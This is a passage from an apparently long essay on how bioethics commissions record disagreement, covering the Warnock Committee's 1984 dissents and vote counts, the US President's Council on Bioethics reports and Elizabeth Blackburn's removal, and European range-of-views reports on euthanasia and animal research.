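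These results are the strongest objection to the claim that requiring unanimity silences minorities. Because the others need a dissenter's consent, they will probably listen to her reasons, even if she eventually gives in. The effect could be similar for other minorities, such as a commission's only disabled member or only religious conservative, but the experiment measured only gender.

Discussion can also reduce disagreement without anyone being silenced. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together about sixty citizens of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants met in ten small groups, each from a single city, and discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The researchers collected each person's opinions privately before and after the discussions.

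The liberal groups became more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative. The range of views also narrowed within nearly every group, even in the private answers, so people were not just being polite. They had heard many arguments for the views they already leaned towards and few against them. A commission of like-minded members could reach sincere agreement in the same way, and interviewing its members would reveal no suppressed dissent. The study had only ten groups, so it cannot show how common this is.

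### What carries over to a commission

None of these experiments studied an ethics commission, and commissions differ from student groups and juries in ways that point in different directions.

Members of a commission work together for months, which gives a doubter time to find an ally. In Asch's experiments, having an ally did the most to help people resist the majority. But over those months the doubter may also come to care about not disappointing her colleagues. Franzen and Mader left open whether friends feel more pressure to conform or find it easier to disagree, which is an important question for commissions.

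Commission members' names appear on the report. The students in Asch's conformity experiments only had to answer in front of a few classmates, whereas a Catholic theologian who signs a report permitting embryo research will have to explain it to her bishop. Such outside loyalties can help a member resist pressure from the group, and they may be one reason the opponents of embryo research on the Warnock Committee did not give up their objections. Members whom nobody outside the commission is watching have less protection against that pressure.

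In the line and jury experiments, a researcher can count mistakes, and much of the dispute about unanimity is over which rule produces fewer. Nobody can count a commission's moral mistakes this way, because there is no known answer to check its decisions against. Results about accuracy therefore apply at most to the factual parts of its work, such as whether a safeguard would prevent abuse. Results about who speaks, how long the group deliberates and whether private opinions match the public decision apply to commissions more easily, because they don't depend on there being a right answer.

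Most of these studies also compared voting rules, while many commissions aim for consensus without requiring it. The difference could matter a lot, because the veto that comes with a unanimity rule is probably why the women in the minority were heard. A lone objector on a commission like Austria's feels the pressure to agree but has no veto, so she could end up with the disadvantages of both rules. A chair who takes the consensus aim seriously might prevent this, but none of the experiments tested a consensus aim without a veto.

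A commission could easily test whether its members agree with the report they sign. Each member would write down her view on the main questions before the first discussion, again before the vote, and once more, anonymously, after the report is finished. The commission could then say whether the last answers matched the signatures. The minister would want to know if a third of the members still disagreed, as a third of the jurors did.

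## Formal dissents and the rules that govern them

A formal dissent shows a minister that some members still disagree, but not always how many. The Warnock Committee's 1984 report to the British government included three signed dissents. On the question that divided the committee most closely, counting only the names under the relevant dissent would have suggested a fairly comfortable majority.

### Counting the signatures

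The committee's work appeared as the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984). In her covering letter, Mary Warnock wrote that it would have been surprising if the 16 members had been united. She noted that they had divided over surrogacy, in which one woman carries a child for another, and over embryo research, the two subjects that worried the public most. But the committee printed no vote counts, so readers have to work them out from the signatures:

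| Recommendation | Members against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all surrogacy agencies, including non-profit ones | Greengross, Davies | 14–2 |
| Allow licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old | Carriline, Marshall, Walker | 13–3 |
| Allow scientists to create embryos for research | Baker, Dyson, Edwards, Greengross; also Carriline, Marshall, Walker | 9–7 |

The last result, on creating embryos for research, was 9 to 7. A footnote to the recommendation names only four of the seven opponents, which suggests a vote of 12 to 4. The other three, Carriline, Marshall and Walker, wanted to ban all embryo research, and wrote in their own dissent that creating embryos for experiments would be even worse than using spare ones.

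The main text is accurate but needs careful reading. The members who accepted research on spare embryos, those left over from fertility treatment, disagreed about creating embryos for research, which "a majority of us" would allow. The summary list at the back, the part a busy minister is most likely to read, includes the same proposal as recommendation 44 without mentioning the disagreement.

The difference matters to anyone who treats the vote as evidence. In the earlier model, where each member judges independently and is right 60% of the time, a 12–4 vote has a likelihood ratio of 1.5⁸, or about 26, and a 9–7 vote has a ratio of 1.5², or 2.25. A reader who was 50% confident in the majority's view beforehand would be 96% confident after a 12–4 vote and 69% confident after a 9–7 vote.

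Eight of the 16 members signed at least one dissent, so only half the committee endorsed the whole report without reservation. The seven members who were doctors or medical scientists favoured creating embryos for research by five to two, while the other nine opposed it by five to four. These numbers are too small to prove that members' professions determined their votes, but a minister might want to know that the majority depended on the medical members.

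All these counts rest on the assumption that members who signed no dissent agreed with the recommendations. Some may have gone along without agreeing, in which case support was even weaker than the 9–7 majority suggests.

### The argument about surrogacy

Wendy Greengross, a general practitioner, and David Davies, the director of a charitable trust, agreed with most of the surrogacy chapter. They accepted its summary of the arguments as fair, opposed surrogacy for mere convenience, and wanted to make it a crime to run a surrogacy agency for profit. The majority also wanted to make it a crime to run a non-profit agency or for a doctor to knowingly help establish a surrogate pregnancy, and they wanted all surrogacy agreements to be unenforceable.

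The two dissenters thought that couples would continue to look for surrogates whatever the committee recommended. A woman without a uterus, or one who had suffered repeated miscarriages, might make a private arrangement with no counselling or medical support. They therefore proposed that a public authority license non-profit agencies with experience of child care, such as adoption agencies, and that only consultant gynaecologists be allowed to refer couples to them. They argued that public opinion had not yet formed and that the law should leave the door "slightly ajar" for a few years so that people could see how surrogacy worked.

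The majority considered a licensed service and rejected it because they thought it would encourage surrogacy. Their disagreement with the dissenters depended partly on whether a ban would mostly stop surrogacy, which would favour the majority's argument, or mostly drive couples to make their own arrangements, which would favour the dissenters'. They also disagreed about values. The majority thought surrogacy nearly always risked exploitation, while the dissenters found this less clear-cut. Warnock recalled in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, a 1985 article, that members began to have moral hesitations once a treatment involved someone outside the couple. Surrogacy involves that third person more than any other treatment the committee studied.

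### The two dissents on embryos

Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker, both social workers, and John Marshall, a professor of neurology, regarded the question of when a person begins to exist as moral rather than scientific, and the majority said much the same. Both sides agreed that the human embryo has a special status. The three dissenters based that status on what the embryo could become. An embryo may develop into a person, but a sperm or an egg by itself will not, even in the best environment. The dissenters concluded that it is wrong to create something with this potential and then deliberately destroy it, even to relieve infertility.

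The majority argued that doctors could not have developed fertility treatment without embryo research. The dissenters replied with the example of heart transplants. The first transplants failed, but surgeons attempted every one in the hope of saving the patient, and the results improved with experience and animal research. The dissenters argued that doctors could improve fertility treatment in the same way, by transferring each embryo in the hope of a birth.

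The dissenters accepted that a clinic might produce more embryos than it could safely transfer, and they would have let it freeze the others or allow them to die. This leaves a gap in the comparison, because an embryo that is about to die anyway seems to lose little if a scientist studies it first. The dissenters answered that doctors who could use spare embryos for research would be tempted to collect more eggs than the patient needed, and "spare" would become a euphemism. They also predicted that scientists would press for a later time limit and for more kinds of research.

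The other dissent, by the lawyer Scott Baker, the theologian A. O. Dyson, the health authority chair N. Edwards, and Greengross, is a single sentence referring readers to three paragraphs of the main text that contain their reasons. These members accepted research on spare embryos but thought it inconsistent to give the embryo a special status and then create one that has no chance of being born. The main text connects their view with the doctrine of double effect, under which an act that would be wrong if chosen for its own sake may be acceptable as a by-product of a well-intentioned one. For example, a clinic that fertilises six eggs to help a couple have a child may have two embryos left over, but it did not create those two for research.

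The nine replied that the distinction makes no difference to the embryo, which is the same kind of thing and will not reach a uterus in either case. They also had practical reasons. Spare embryos tend to be the weaker ones, because clinics transfer the best, and couples would keep more of them as freezing improved. Research on fertilisation sometimes produces an embryo, so a ban on creating embryos would rule that research out.

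### Why fourteen days

Thirteen members accepted some embryo research and so needed to decide when it must stop. The committee received several proposals:

| Limit after fertilisation | Reason | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 days | The embryo begins to implant in the uterus | Some groups that gave evidence |
| 11 to 13 days | Implantation is complete | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
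| 14 days | Not given in the report | British Medical Association |
| 17 days | Early neural development begins | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| 22 to 23 days, less a safety margin | The first beginnings of a nervous system, without which there can be no pain | People who counted only benefit and harm |

The committee chose 14 days because a line of cells called the primitive streak appears in the embryo around the fifteenth day. Identical twins cannot form after this stage, so the committee took it as the start of the embryo's development as an individual.

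A legal limit does not need a biological turning point, so the committee could set one even though it had just written that development is continuous and that no stage matters more than another. Similarly, a country needs a voting age even though people do not mature on a particular birthday, and 18 is easier to defend than 8 or 38. The committee wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and the primitive streak was a reason to put it at two weeks rather than four. Inspectors could also enforce a limit counted in days, which would have been impossible with one based on when the nervous system starts working, because nobody knew when that was.

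In the foreword, the committee made a more general case for such limits. Its members did not think a calculation of benefits and harms could show whether a procedure was acceptable, and they did not expect everyone to accept one set of principles. But the evidence they received suggested that nearly everyone wanted some limits. They therefore aimed for laws that people could "praise and admire" as a whole, even if they wished some details were different. The law would set a minimum, and individuals could hold themselves to stricter rules.

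The argument that objectors are free not to take part works better for fertility treatment than for research. A couple who object to donated sperm can refuse it. But someone who thinks a ten-day-old embryo has a right to life wants to stop other people from experimenting on it, so being free not to do so herself does not meet her objection. In the House of Lords, the Marquess of Reading argued that no moment in the human life cycle is as significant as fertilisation, and that destroying an embryo in a laboratory is harder to justify than abortion because the embryo threatens nobody (Hansard, the official record of debates).

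The 14-day limit lies between the proposals, and Benjamin called it a compromise, but the committee defended it with an argument about individual development and did not say that any member had made a concession to reach it. Baker, Dyson, Edwards and Greengross accepted the limit for spare embryos, while three other members opposed research at any stage.

### How Parliament used the dissents

The government told the Lords on 31 October 1984 that it wanted a period of public debate because opinions differed so widely, and it mentioned the committee's own divisions (Hansard, 1984). In the same debate, the Bishop of Chelmsford pointed out that seven of the 16 members had signed a dissent on research, a total the committee had not given, and wondered whether there was enough consensus to follow the majority.

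Three weeks later, Michael Meacher opened for the opposition in the House of Commons, though he spoke for himself. He also counted seven dissenters, then described the dispute as one between a majority who wanted a 14-day limit and a minority who wanted a complete ban on embryo research (Hansard (1984)). Only three members wanted a ban, but anyone who had not read the report could have left the debate believing that nearly half the committee did.

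Leo Abse made the opposite mistake when he told the Commons that the members had heard from the whole scientific world and concluded that research on specially created embryos was necessary. He didn't say that seven of them disagreed (Hansard (1984)). German politicians have likewise quoted whichever side of a divided ethics council suited them. Sir Gerard Vaughan, a doctor and Conservative MP, praised the committee for insisting on limits and agreed with it about surrogacy, but rejected embryo research even in the first 14 days.

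Parliament legislated first on surrogacy, after newspapers reported that a paid British surrogate had given birth in January 1985. The Surrogacy Arrangements Act, passed that July, banned commercial agencies but not non-profit ones. On this point the Act followed two dissenters rather than their fourteen colleagues, although Parliament did not set up the licensing system the two had asked for. Horsey (2017) writes in *Warnock Report (1984)* that the regulation of surrogacy stemming from the committee's work has lasted for over thirty years.

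At first, the three who opposed all embryo research seemed likely to win. In February 1985, MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child, but the bill ran out of time. The government then drafted two alternative clauses, one banning research and one permitting it under licence, and let MPs and peers vote as they wished. In 1990 the Lords voted to allow research by 234 to 80, and the Commons by 364 to 193.

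The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 set the limit at 14 days, or when the primitive streak appears, if that is sooner. It also allowed scientists to create embryos for research under licence, as the nine had wanted on the question that nearly tied the committee. Hammond Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos and Evidence*, describes the report as the basis of British law on embryo research.

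### Designing a dissent rule

A commission that allows dissents has to decide who may write one, whether to print names, how long it can be, whether the majority may reply, and where to put the dissents and any replies. The Warnock dissents show how much these choices affect what readers learn.

An individual right to dissent is the safest arrangement for a minority. The act of parliament that governs the German Ethics Council lets members express a dissenting view in the council's opinion without their colleagues' permission. The mandate of the European Group on Ethics, an EU body, instead requires the group to include any dissenting view in an opinion that is not unanimous. Either rule prevents a majority from leaving out an objection it considers too eccentric to print, though it may sometimes have to print one that is.

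Naming dissenters can show how a commission voted on each recommendation. If the Warnock Committee had written only that three members opposed all embryo research and four opposed creating embryos for it, readers could not have told whether the vote on creating embryos was 12–4, with the three included in the four, or 9–7, with seven different people opposed. But names can also expose members to pressure from employers, churches or campaigners. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on disputed posts, publishes minority views without names. A commission that does the same should at least print the full vote on each recommendation.

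The right length for a dissent depends on what the main text already says. Greengross and Davies took nine numbered paragraphs to dissent on surrogacy because they were proposing a different policy. The four who objected to creating embryos needed only a sentence, because the committee had already set out their argument well in three paragraphs. But late edits to the main text can weaken a dissent that relies on it, as would have happened if someone had shortened those paragraphs after the four signed. A commission should therefore let dissenters approve the final version of any passage they refer to.

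A majority that can reply to a dissent has to deal with awkward arguments in public. The American National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, published an example in *Firearms and Violence* (2005). The committee found that the evidence did not show whether laws allowing people to carry concealed guns raised or lowered crime. One member, the political scientist James Q. Wilson, thought the evidence suggested that the laws reduced murder. His dissent is in an appendix and the committee's response is in the next one, so readers can compare the two. The Warnock majority printed no such reply, so nobody knows how it would have answered the charge that doctors would collect too many eggs. If a majority does reply, the dissenter should be able to see the reply and revise her text, so that the larger side doesn't get the last word just because it is larger.

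A dissent's position in a report affects who reads it. The Warnock Committee placed its dissents fairly well, with footnotes beside the disputed recommendations, the full texts near the end, and a mention in the covering letter. Its mistake was to leave them out of the list of recommendations. A minister would have learned more from the vote, "(9–7)", printed after number 44 in that list than from the footnote.

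### Do dissents make advice weaker?

Abram and Wolf thought that a divided commission could not persuade anyone. The Warnock recommendations do not fit this theory well, since Parliament adopted the one that passed by 9 to 7 and rejected part of the one that passed by 14 to 2. Three recommendations are weak evidence, however, particularly as a newspaper scandal sped up the surrogacy law. The government also cited the committee's divisions when it chose to consult. Had the committee been united, Parliament might have passed a law on embryos before 1990. But the split did not stop the committee's advice from becoming law, and Parliament would probably have argued about embryos for years anyway.

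The right to dissent may also harden positions. A member who knows she can publish her own view has less reason to look for common ground, and once she has signed a statement she may be embarrassed to change her mind. This could well happen if members start drafting dissents in the first month. The Warnock dissenters show little sign of it. Greengross and Davies listed their points of agreement before their disagreements, and the three who opposed all research still signed the main report subject to their reservations. Warnock's committee also reported that everyone's feelings had changed during the work. A commission can reduce the risk by asking for dissents only after it has a nearly final draft, as long as it gives members enough time to write them.

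A commission can also print dissents as tokens, to look open while ignoring the dissenters' arguments. A reader can check for this by asking whether the main text would be different if the dissenters had never joined. In the Department of Health & Social Security report, the committee spent three paragraphs on the case against creating embryos and two on the case for it, and the surrogacy dissenters vouched for its summary of the arguments. This is some evidence that dissents make a majority fairer, since people summarise an opponent more carefully when she can correct them in the same volume. It is not conclusive, because a conscientious chair might have insisted on fair summaries anyway.

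### Arguments that came back

Defenders of dissents also value them as a record for people who reopen the question later. The three who opposed embryo research predicted that the limits on both the timing and the type of research would erode. They were wrong about timing for at least forty years after the report, when the 14-day limit was still law. They were partly right about the type of research. The 1990 Act limited research mainly to infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disorders, but in 2001 Parliament extended it to serious disease in general, which opened the way for stem cell research.

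The view of Baker, Dyson, Edwards and Greengross lost in Britain but became the rule in much of Europe. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine, which Britain has not signed, forbids creating embryos for research but lets countries allow research on other embryos.

Günter Virt, an Austrian theologian on the European Group on Ethics, dissented alone in 2002 when his colleagues supported allowing patents on some inventions based on human embryonic stem cells. Virt objected that nobody could obtain such cells without destroying embryos, so patents would reward that destruction. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Brüstle v Greenpeace* that an invention is not patentable if it requires the prior destruction of human embryos. The judges were interpreting a directive and may not have been influenced by Virt, but readers of the 2002 opinion could have anticipated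 the argument from his dissent.

The surrogacy dissent took the longest to gain official support. In 2023 the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, recommended that non-profit organisations supervise surrogacy under a public regulator. Greengross and Davies had proposed much the same thing 39 years earlier. Such cases don't show that dissenters are usually ahead of their time, because people rarely go back to look for the dissents that were never adopted. By contrast, the complete ban on embryo research that Carriline, Marshall and Walker wanted has not become British law.

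## Reports that set out a range of views

Some reports that set out a range of views make no recommendations for members to dissent from. In principle, every member can sign such a report, provided they all think it describes their positions fairly. The President's Council on Bioethics, which President Bush had told not to put consensus first, tried the range-of-views format both with and without recommendations. Its 2002 report on cloning printed two rival recommendations and the names of their supporters. Its 2004 report on stem cells made no recommendations, and two members publicly complained about it.

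### Ten to seven on cloning

In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the members of the President's Council on Bioethics agreed unanimously that nobody should clone an embryo to produce a child. They split over cloning embryos for medical research, in which scientists take stem cells from an embryo a few days old, destroying it. Ten members recommended a four-year moratorium on this research, and seven wanted it to go ahead under regulation. The eighteenth member missed most of the meetings and took no position, according to CBS News' *Bush Advisers Reject Cloning Ban*.

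The ten did not all want the same thing. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender, one of the ten, explained in The New Atlantis' *On Bioethics in Public* that three of them favoured a moratorium but not a permanent ban. That divides the Council into three groups:

| Preferred policy on cloning embryos for research | Members |
|---|---|
| A permanent ban, with a moratorium for now | 7 |
| A moratorium only | 3 |
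| Research now, under regulation | 7 |

The Council was therefore ten to seven in favour of stopping the research and ten to seven against banning it permanently. Supporters of the research emphasised the second majority, and CBS News reported the result as a rejection of the permanent ban Bush wanted. A journalist could have reported just as accurately that most of the Council wanted to stop the research.

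The majority printed its members' different reasons for supporting a four-year moratorium, so readers could largely tell who had compromised. Some members wrote that the research could never be ethical and that a moratorium would give them time to persuade the country. Others wanted the time to draw up regulations. The moratorium was a compromise for the first group, but the second seems to have got the policy it preferred.

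The Council also let supporters and opponents of the research write their own moral cases in the first person. The supporters presented two positions. Most of them thought an early embryo deserved special respect, though less than a person, and would have allowed research only in its first fourteen days. A few thought it deserved no more respect than other human cells and saw no special moral problem. Every member could also add a personal statement, and fourteen did. A consensus report would probably have left out the distinction between the two groups of supporters, because it didn't affect how they voted.

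Months of discussion may have changed few votes. Meilaender recalls that the journalist Ronald Bailey studied the members' published views when the Council was new and predicted a 10–8 vote against cloning for research. Meilaender cites the forecast to show that a careful observer could see that the members did not all think alike. It also suggests that the appointments largely settled the result. But the Council's main task was to explain the disagreement, and a member can understand an opponent's argument much better without changing sides.

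### "Some argue", "others contend"

The President's Council on Bioethics' *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* appeared in January 2004. Under the policy President Bush had announced in August 2001, federal money could pay for research on embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed at the time of the announcement. Some members thought this held back research that could save lives, and others thought even this policy risked weakening respect for early human life. The Council wrote that its members had held their personal views "in abeyance" and recommended no change to the policy.

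The chapter on ethics mostly attributes arguments to unnamed people. On whether the government should respect scientists' freedom to do research, for example, it goes roughly like this:

1. Some opponents of the policy argue that research is a form of expression, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects.
2. Others contend that this is far-fetched, because manipulating living matter in a laboratory is an action rather than speech.
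3. At least one commentator adds that refusing to pay for research does not forbid it.
4. Some critics point out that scientists already accept restrictions that protect human subjects.

The chapter gives two paragraphs to the case for freedom of research and three to replies, which its supporters have no chance to answer. It treats the duty to relieve suffering much more generously, calling its moral claims "extremely powerful". This difference doesn't prove that the Council was biased, since the argument for freedom of research may simply be weak, but a reader cannot tell who decided how to treat each argument.

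The reader also cannot tell what most members thought. Phrases such as "many observers" and "one commentator" roughly indicate how common an argument was in public debate, not among members. According to footnotes in the introduction, Alfonso Gómez-Lobo and Robert George thought the question was whether embryos are human beings, whom it is wrong to destroy for the sake of other goals, and Michael Gazzaniga thought the earliest embryos had no moral status. Elsewhere the Council usually refers to "some Members".

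In the covering letter to the report by the President's Council on Bioethics (2004), the chair, Leon Kass, told President Bush that he wanted all sides to understand that their opponents "have something vital to defend". Russo reports in *No decision on stem cells* that a puzzled audience member at the launch asked why the report made no recommendations. Kass answered that the field was young and the president's policy even younger.

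This reason is not very convincing. Cloning for research was even less developed in 2002, when nobody had published evidence of growing a cloned human embryo to the stage where scientists could take stem cells from it. The Council still made two recommendations that year. But it had a stronger reason to make them then, because the Senate was considering several bills on cloning.

### Blackburn and Rowley's complaint

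Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist, and Janet Rowley, a geneticist who studied cancer, had voted to allow cloning for research. They knew when they joined the Council that they would be in the minority. In *Reason as Our Guide*, Blackburn and Rowley (2004) wrote that they had agreed to join only after Kass and Bush assured them that the Council's statements would take account of their views.

Blackburn and Rowley's essay criticised two reports that made no recommendations. One was *Beyond Therapy* (2003), about using biotechnology to improve healthy people. The report quoted a researcher as saying that the real goal of research on ageing was "to keep people alive forever". Blackburn and Rowley asked the Council to add quotations from more typical scientists, but it declined. They also thought the report gave the false impression that extending healthy life would always reduce fertility.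 They had supplied research showing that the two were not necessarily connected, and they later found the supposed trade-off in a magazine article about the report.

Blackburn and Rowley complained that the stem cell report left out important facts or did not make them clear. Adult stem cells come from the tissues of children and adults, so researchers can collect them without destroying an embryo. If adult cells worked as well as embryonic cells, there would be little reason to use embryos. Blackburn and Rowley argued that scientists understood embryonic cells far better than adult ones and had good evidence that embryonic cells could develop into many more kinds of tissue. In some experiments, adult cells that seemed to turn into other types might only have fused with other cells.

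Part of this complaint was unfair. Blackburn and Rowley wrote that the report did not make clear that the best-understood adult stem cells are those that form blood, but the Council had written almost exactly this on the third page. They also acknowledged that the report had mentioned one of their other cautions. The real disagreement was over which kind of cell was more valuable. The Council wrote that not enough was known to say, while Blackburn and Rowley thought the existing evidence clearly favoured embryonic cells.

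The journal that published the two scientists' essay later printed several replies. Cook (2004), in *Ethics as Our Guide*, accepted that their criticisms were probably well founded, but argued that a more persuasive account of the benefits would not settle whether it is wrong to destroy embryos. Sinsheimer (2004), in *Beyond Therapy …*, regretted that the Council had lost Blackburn but thought the two scientists were avoiding the Council's main worry. They had argued that many of the changes it feared were not yet possible, and he replied that scientists should consider what would happen if their research succeeded.

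Cook's point holds for people who object to destroying embryos under any circumstances. But others oppose the research only because they believe adult cells can be used instead, and for them a misleading account of adult cells is a moral problem too. McLaren (2004) therefore argued in *Scientists and Bioethics Councils* that any such council of ten to twenty people needs at least two or three scientists who know the field.

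The complaint also exposes a weakness in the format, which may give members no place to record dissent. In 2002, Blackburn and Rowley could each attach a personal statement to the cloning report. The stem cell report had appendices for official documents and for papers by outside experts, which the Council printed unedited, but its list of contents includes no statements by members. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reports in *President's Council on Bioethics* that Blackburn said the Council had not included a dissenting opinion she submitted. Even when a report makes no recommendations, a member can think that it misdescribes the evidence or her own view.

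### Blackburn's removal

On 27 February 2004, about six weeks after the stem cell report appeared, the White House ended the terms of Blackburn and the ethicist William May and appointed Benjamin Carson, Peter Lawler and Diana Schaub to the council. The Advocate (2004) reported that Schaub had described research on embryonic cells as "the evil of the willful destruction of innocent human life" and that Lawler wanted to make abortion illegal. A White House spokeswoman said the aim was to bring in people with other expertise and experience. Blackburn said Bush was "stacking the council with the compliant".

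According to Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past*, Kass said in the *Washington Post* that it was "simply false" that Blackburn's opinions had anything to do with her replacement. He praised her contribution, pointed to the views of the members who remained, and said that May had asked to leave. He also told Zorich (2004), in *A Bush Bioethics Brawl*, that the council was "diverse by design."

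The cloning vote provides some evidence on both sides. Blackburn and May were both in the minority of seven. If the White House had chosen two of the 17 voting members at random, the chance of picking two from the minority would have been about 15% (7/17 × 6/16). That is suspicious but far from conclusive, and if May did ask to leave, only Blackburn's removal needs explaining. Kass could also point out that five of the seven remained. But if the three new members had agreed with the majority, a second vote on the moratorium would have gone 13–5.

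Blackburn later said in a *New York Times* interview, quoted by Reason, that the White House had asked whom she voted for when it vetted her for the Council. She also said that Kass disliked her persistent requests for evidence. Kass's account and hers could both be partly true, since a chair can value disagreement in general and still tire of one member. Whatever the motive, the Council lost one of its few working biologists shortly after she criticised how it presented biology.

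### Why defend a report that recommends nothing?

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar who voted with the majority on cloning, did not think every commission should copy the Council. In *Inclusion, Access, and Civility in Public Bioethics* (2017), she wrote that seeking consensus may be best when a commission's job is to make policy, but that it can produce "a bland and anemic version of bioethics". The Council's job was mainly to explore contested ideas in depth. She wanted a future commission to include people with different political views and people with practical experience of the problems, according to BioEdge's *If Trump moves on bioethics, what kind of commission should he create?* Alexander Capron, by contrast, thought a commission was most persuasive when unanimous.

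Meilaender defended the Council more strongly. He thought it did its best work when it asked what medicine is for, a question on which people with different religions and philosophies are unlikely to agree. His best example is a short report from 2005 on obtaining cells like embryonic stem cells without destroying embryos. The Council examined four proposals that might satisfy both sides, rather than choosing between medical progress and respect for embryos. One was to return ordinary body cells to a more flexible state, and scientists soon did roughly this.

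A laboratory made that discovery, so the report deserves little credit for it. But the example shows why a commission might keep a disagreement open for a while. If this commission had declared in 2005 that embryos matter less than patients, or that they matter more, its members would have had less reason to look for a method both sides could accept.

There is also a political argument for reports that describe several positions. Brown (2009), in *Three Ways to Politicize Bioethics*, argued that a single recommendation lets politicians blame a commission for their own decisions, while a report that informs public debate makes it easier for citizens to challenge those decisions. However, politicians can ignore a range of views at least as easily as a recommendation, and the Council's history gives Brown's argument only limited support. Bush announced his stem cell policy in the same speech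 in which he promised to create the Council, so he had already made his decision.

On 10 June 2009, the Council's members received letters ending their service the next day, although the Council formally existed until the end of September. Meilaender reports that a White House press officer told the *New York Times* that the Council had been "a philosophically leaning advisory group", and that the Obama administration wanted a body that would offer "practical policy options". Meilaender objected that the cloning report had offered two policies and that a 2004 report on reproductive technology had recommended legislation. Both points are true, but the stem cell report and *Beyond Therapy* fit the White House's description well. Dresser had accepted that consensus might suit a body whose main job was policy, so she and Obama's officials agreed about a good deal.

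### Four European versions

Some European commissions have used the format on questions that a parliament or court would soon have to decide. Belgium's Advisory Committee on Bioethics did so in its first opinion, on euthanasia, in 1997. It set out four possible policies:

- Parliament could change the criminal law so that doctors who performed euthanasia under certain conditions would commit no offence.
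- Euthanasia could remain a crime, but a doctor could plead necessity, and the authorities would review the case afterwards.
- Doctors could have to consult others before making any major decision at the end of a patient's life, including a decision about euthanasia.
- The ban could stay as it was.

This is more useful to a legislator than a list of moral theories would be. The second and third policies differ mainly in whether the check on the doctor comes after the patient's death or before it, and someone undecided about euthanasia in principle can have a clear opinion about that.

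Italy's National Bioethics Committee published an opinion on medically assisted suicide in July 2019, while the Constitutional Court was waiting for Parliament to act. Some members opposed legalisation and others supported it. A third group focused on the danger that a law for a few exceptional cases would gradually spread to others, especially where patients could not get good palliative care. The committee also made recommendations that members on different sides could support, such as better access to palliative care. The third position is valuable because it rests partly on a prediction, so evidence from countries with such laws could change the minds of people who hold it, though probably not of people who think assisted suicide is wrong in itself.

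The Danish Council of Ethics often describes several positions and says which members hold them. When it advised on euthanasia in October 2023, 16 of its 17 members recommended against legalising it. Without this count, two positions described at equal length might have left readers thinking that the council was evenly divided.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics combined a range of views with a joint statement in *The Ethics of Research Involving Animals* (2005). Its working party included scientists, philosophers and people from animal-protection organisations, and the report described four positions:

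| Position | Main claim |
|---|---|
| "Anything goes" | If people find research on animals valuable, it needs no further moral justification. |
| "On balance justification" | Harm to animals matters, but the benefits to people often outweigh it. |
| "Moral dilemma" | Using animals wrongs them, but giving up the research neglects human health, so either choice is wrong in some way. |
| "Abolitionist" | Experiments that harm animals are wrong and should stop. |

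The working party noted that none of its members held the "anything goes" view. Readers might otherwise have assumed that about a quarter of the members did.

All the members then signed a statement of what they agreed on, including the ultimate goal of getting the benefits of research without harming animals. An abolitionist and a scientist who experiments on mice can both support that goal while disagreeing completely about whether experiments should go ahead now. The statement could still be useful, because both have a reason to want more money for alternatives. Printing it alongside the four positions also made it clear that the members had not all agreed that the experiments were acceptable.

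### How a range of views can mislead

The President's Council warned readers of its stem cell report that its method "tends to present all arguments as equal in importance or prevalence", and promised to indicate which had mattered most in public debate. This false balance does most harm when the dispute is about facts. If nearly all the evidence shows that one type of cell can do something and another can't, a report that gives both sides equal space misleads its readers, even if it describes each side accurately. A commission should therefore say how strong the evidence is before it describes the moral positions that depend on it. It should also have outside scientists check that part, as the US National Academies do by sending their reports to independent reviewers. Printing experts' papers in an appendix, as the President's Council did, is a weaker protection, because the members can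 still summarise them badly in the main text.

People also tend to state an opponent's view in the form that is easiest to refute. The Council's cloning report largely avoided this by letting each position's supporters write the case for it. If no member of a commission holds a particular view, the commission can ask an outsider who does to write the case for it, or at least to check the draft. The Nuffield Council went some way towards this by putting people from animal-protection organisations on its working party.

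The order of the text can give even fair authors an advantage. In the summary of the cloning report, the case against the research comes second, and the opponents use it to call one of the supporters' positions "simply mistaken" and the other "unconvincing". The supporters have no matching chance to criticise the opponents. The obvious remedy is for each side to reply once to the other, as the committee on gun laws and its dissenter more or less did in 2005.

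Commissions can easily report how many members held each view, as the Danish council, the German Ethics Council and the cloning report all did. Ideally they would count members' views on more than one question, since a single count of ten to seven did not show that three members wanted a moratorium but no ban. Even complete numbers describe only the commission. Opinion polls have usually found that most Danes favour legal euthanasia, while 16 of the Danish council's 17 members recommended against it. The members may have thought about the risks more carefully than the public has, but readers need both figures to ask why they differ.

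The hardest problem with these reports is that someone has to decide which positions to include. Personal statements and dissents help only the commission's members. A commission could invite the public to point out positions missing from a draft, then list those it decided to exclude and explain why. Many public bodies consult on drafts, but none of the commissions described here seems to publish such a list routinely.

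Membership also needs a check, because a view is more likely to get a fair hearing if a member holds it. In *Free the National Bioethics Commission*, published in Issues in Science and Technology the summer before Blackburn's removal, Arthur Caplan complained that the White House had chosen the Council to reflect the president's opposition to abortion. If so, the 10–7 vote suggests that the effort was only moderately successful. Caplan proposed letting non-political bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences choose most of the members, but Obama's commission again consisted of presidential appointees.

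The academy itself suggests a less drastic remedy. According to Brown, it advises federal advisory committees to ask new members about their political views in private, after appointing them, and to add people if the group is one-sided. If the White House had followed the spirit of this advice in 2004, it could have kept Blackburn and given one of the new members the Council's empty eighteenth seat.

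## What governments do with divided advice

Abram and Wolf thought that a divided commission has no influence. The sociologists Bogner and Menz, in *Bioethical Controversies and Policy Advice* (2005), think almost the opposite. They argue that governments can use a divided commission perfectly well, and that its disagreement can even make a political decision more legitimate. The argument goes roughly like this:

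1. People regard a decision as political only if it could have gone the other way.
2. When all the experts agree, a politician who follows them seems merely to carry out their instructions.
3. When experts disagree about a moral question, expertise evidently cannot settle it.
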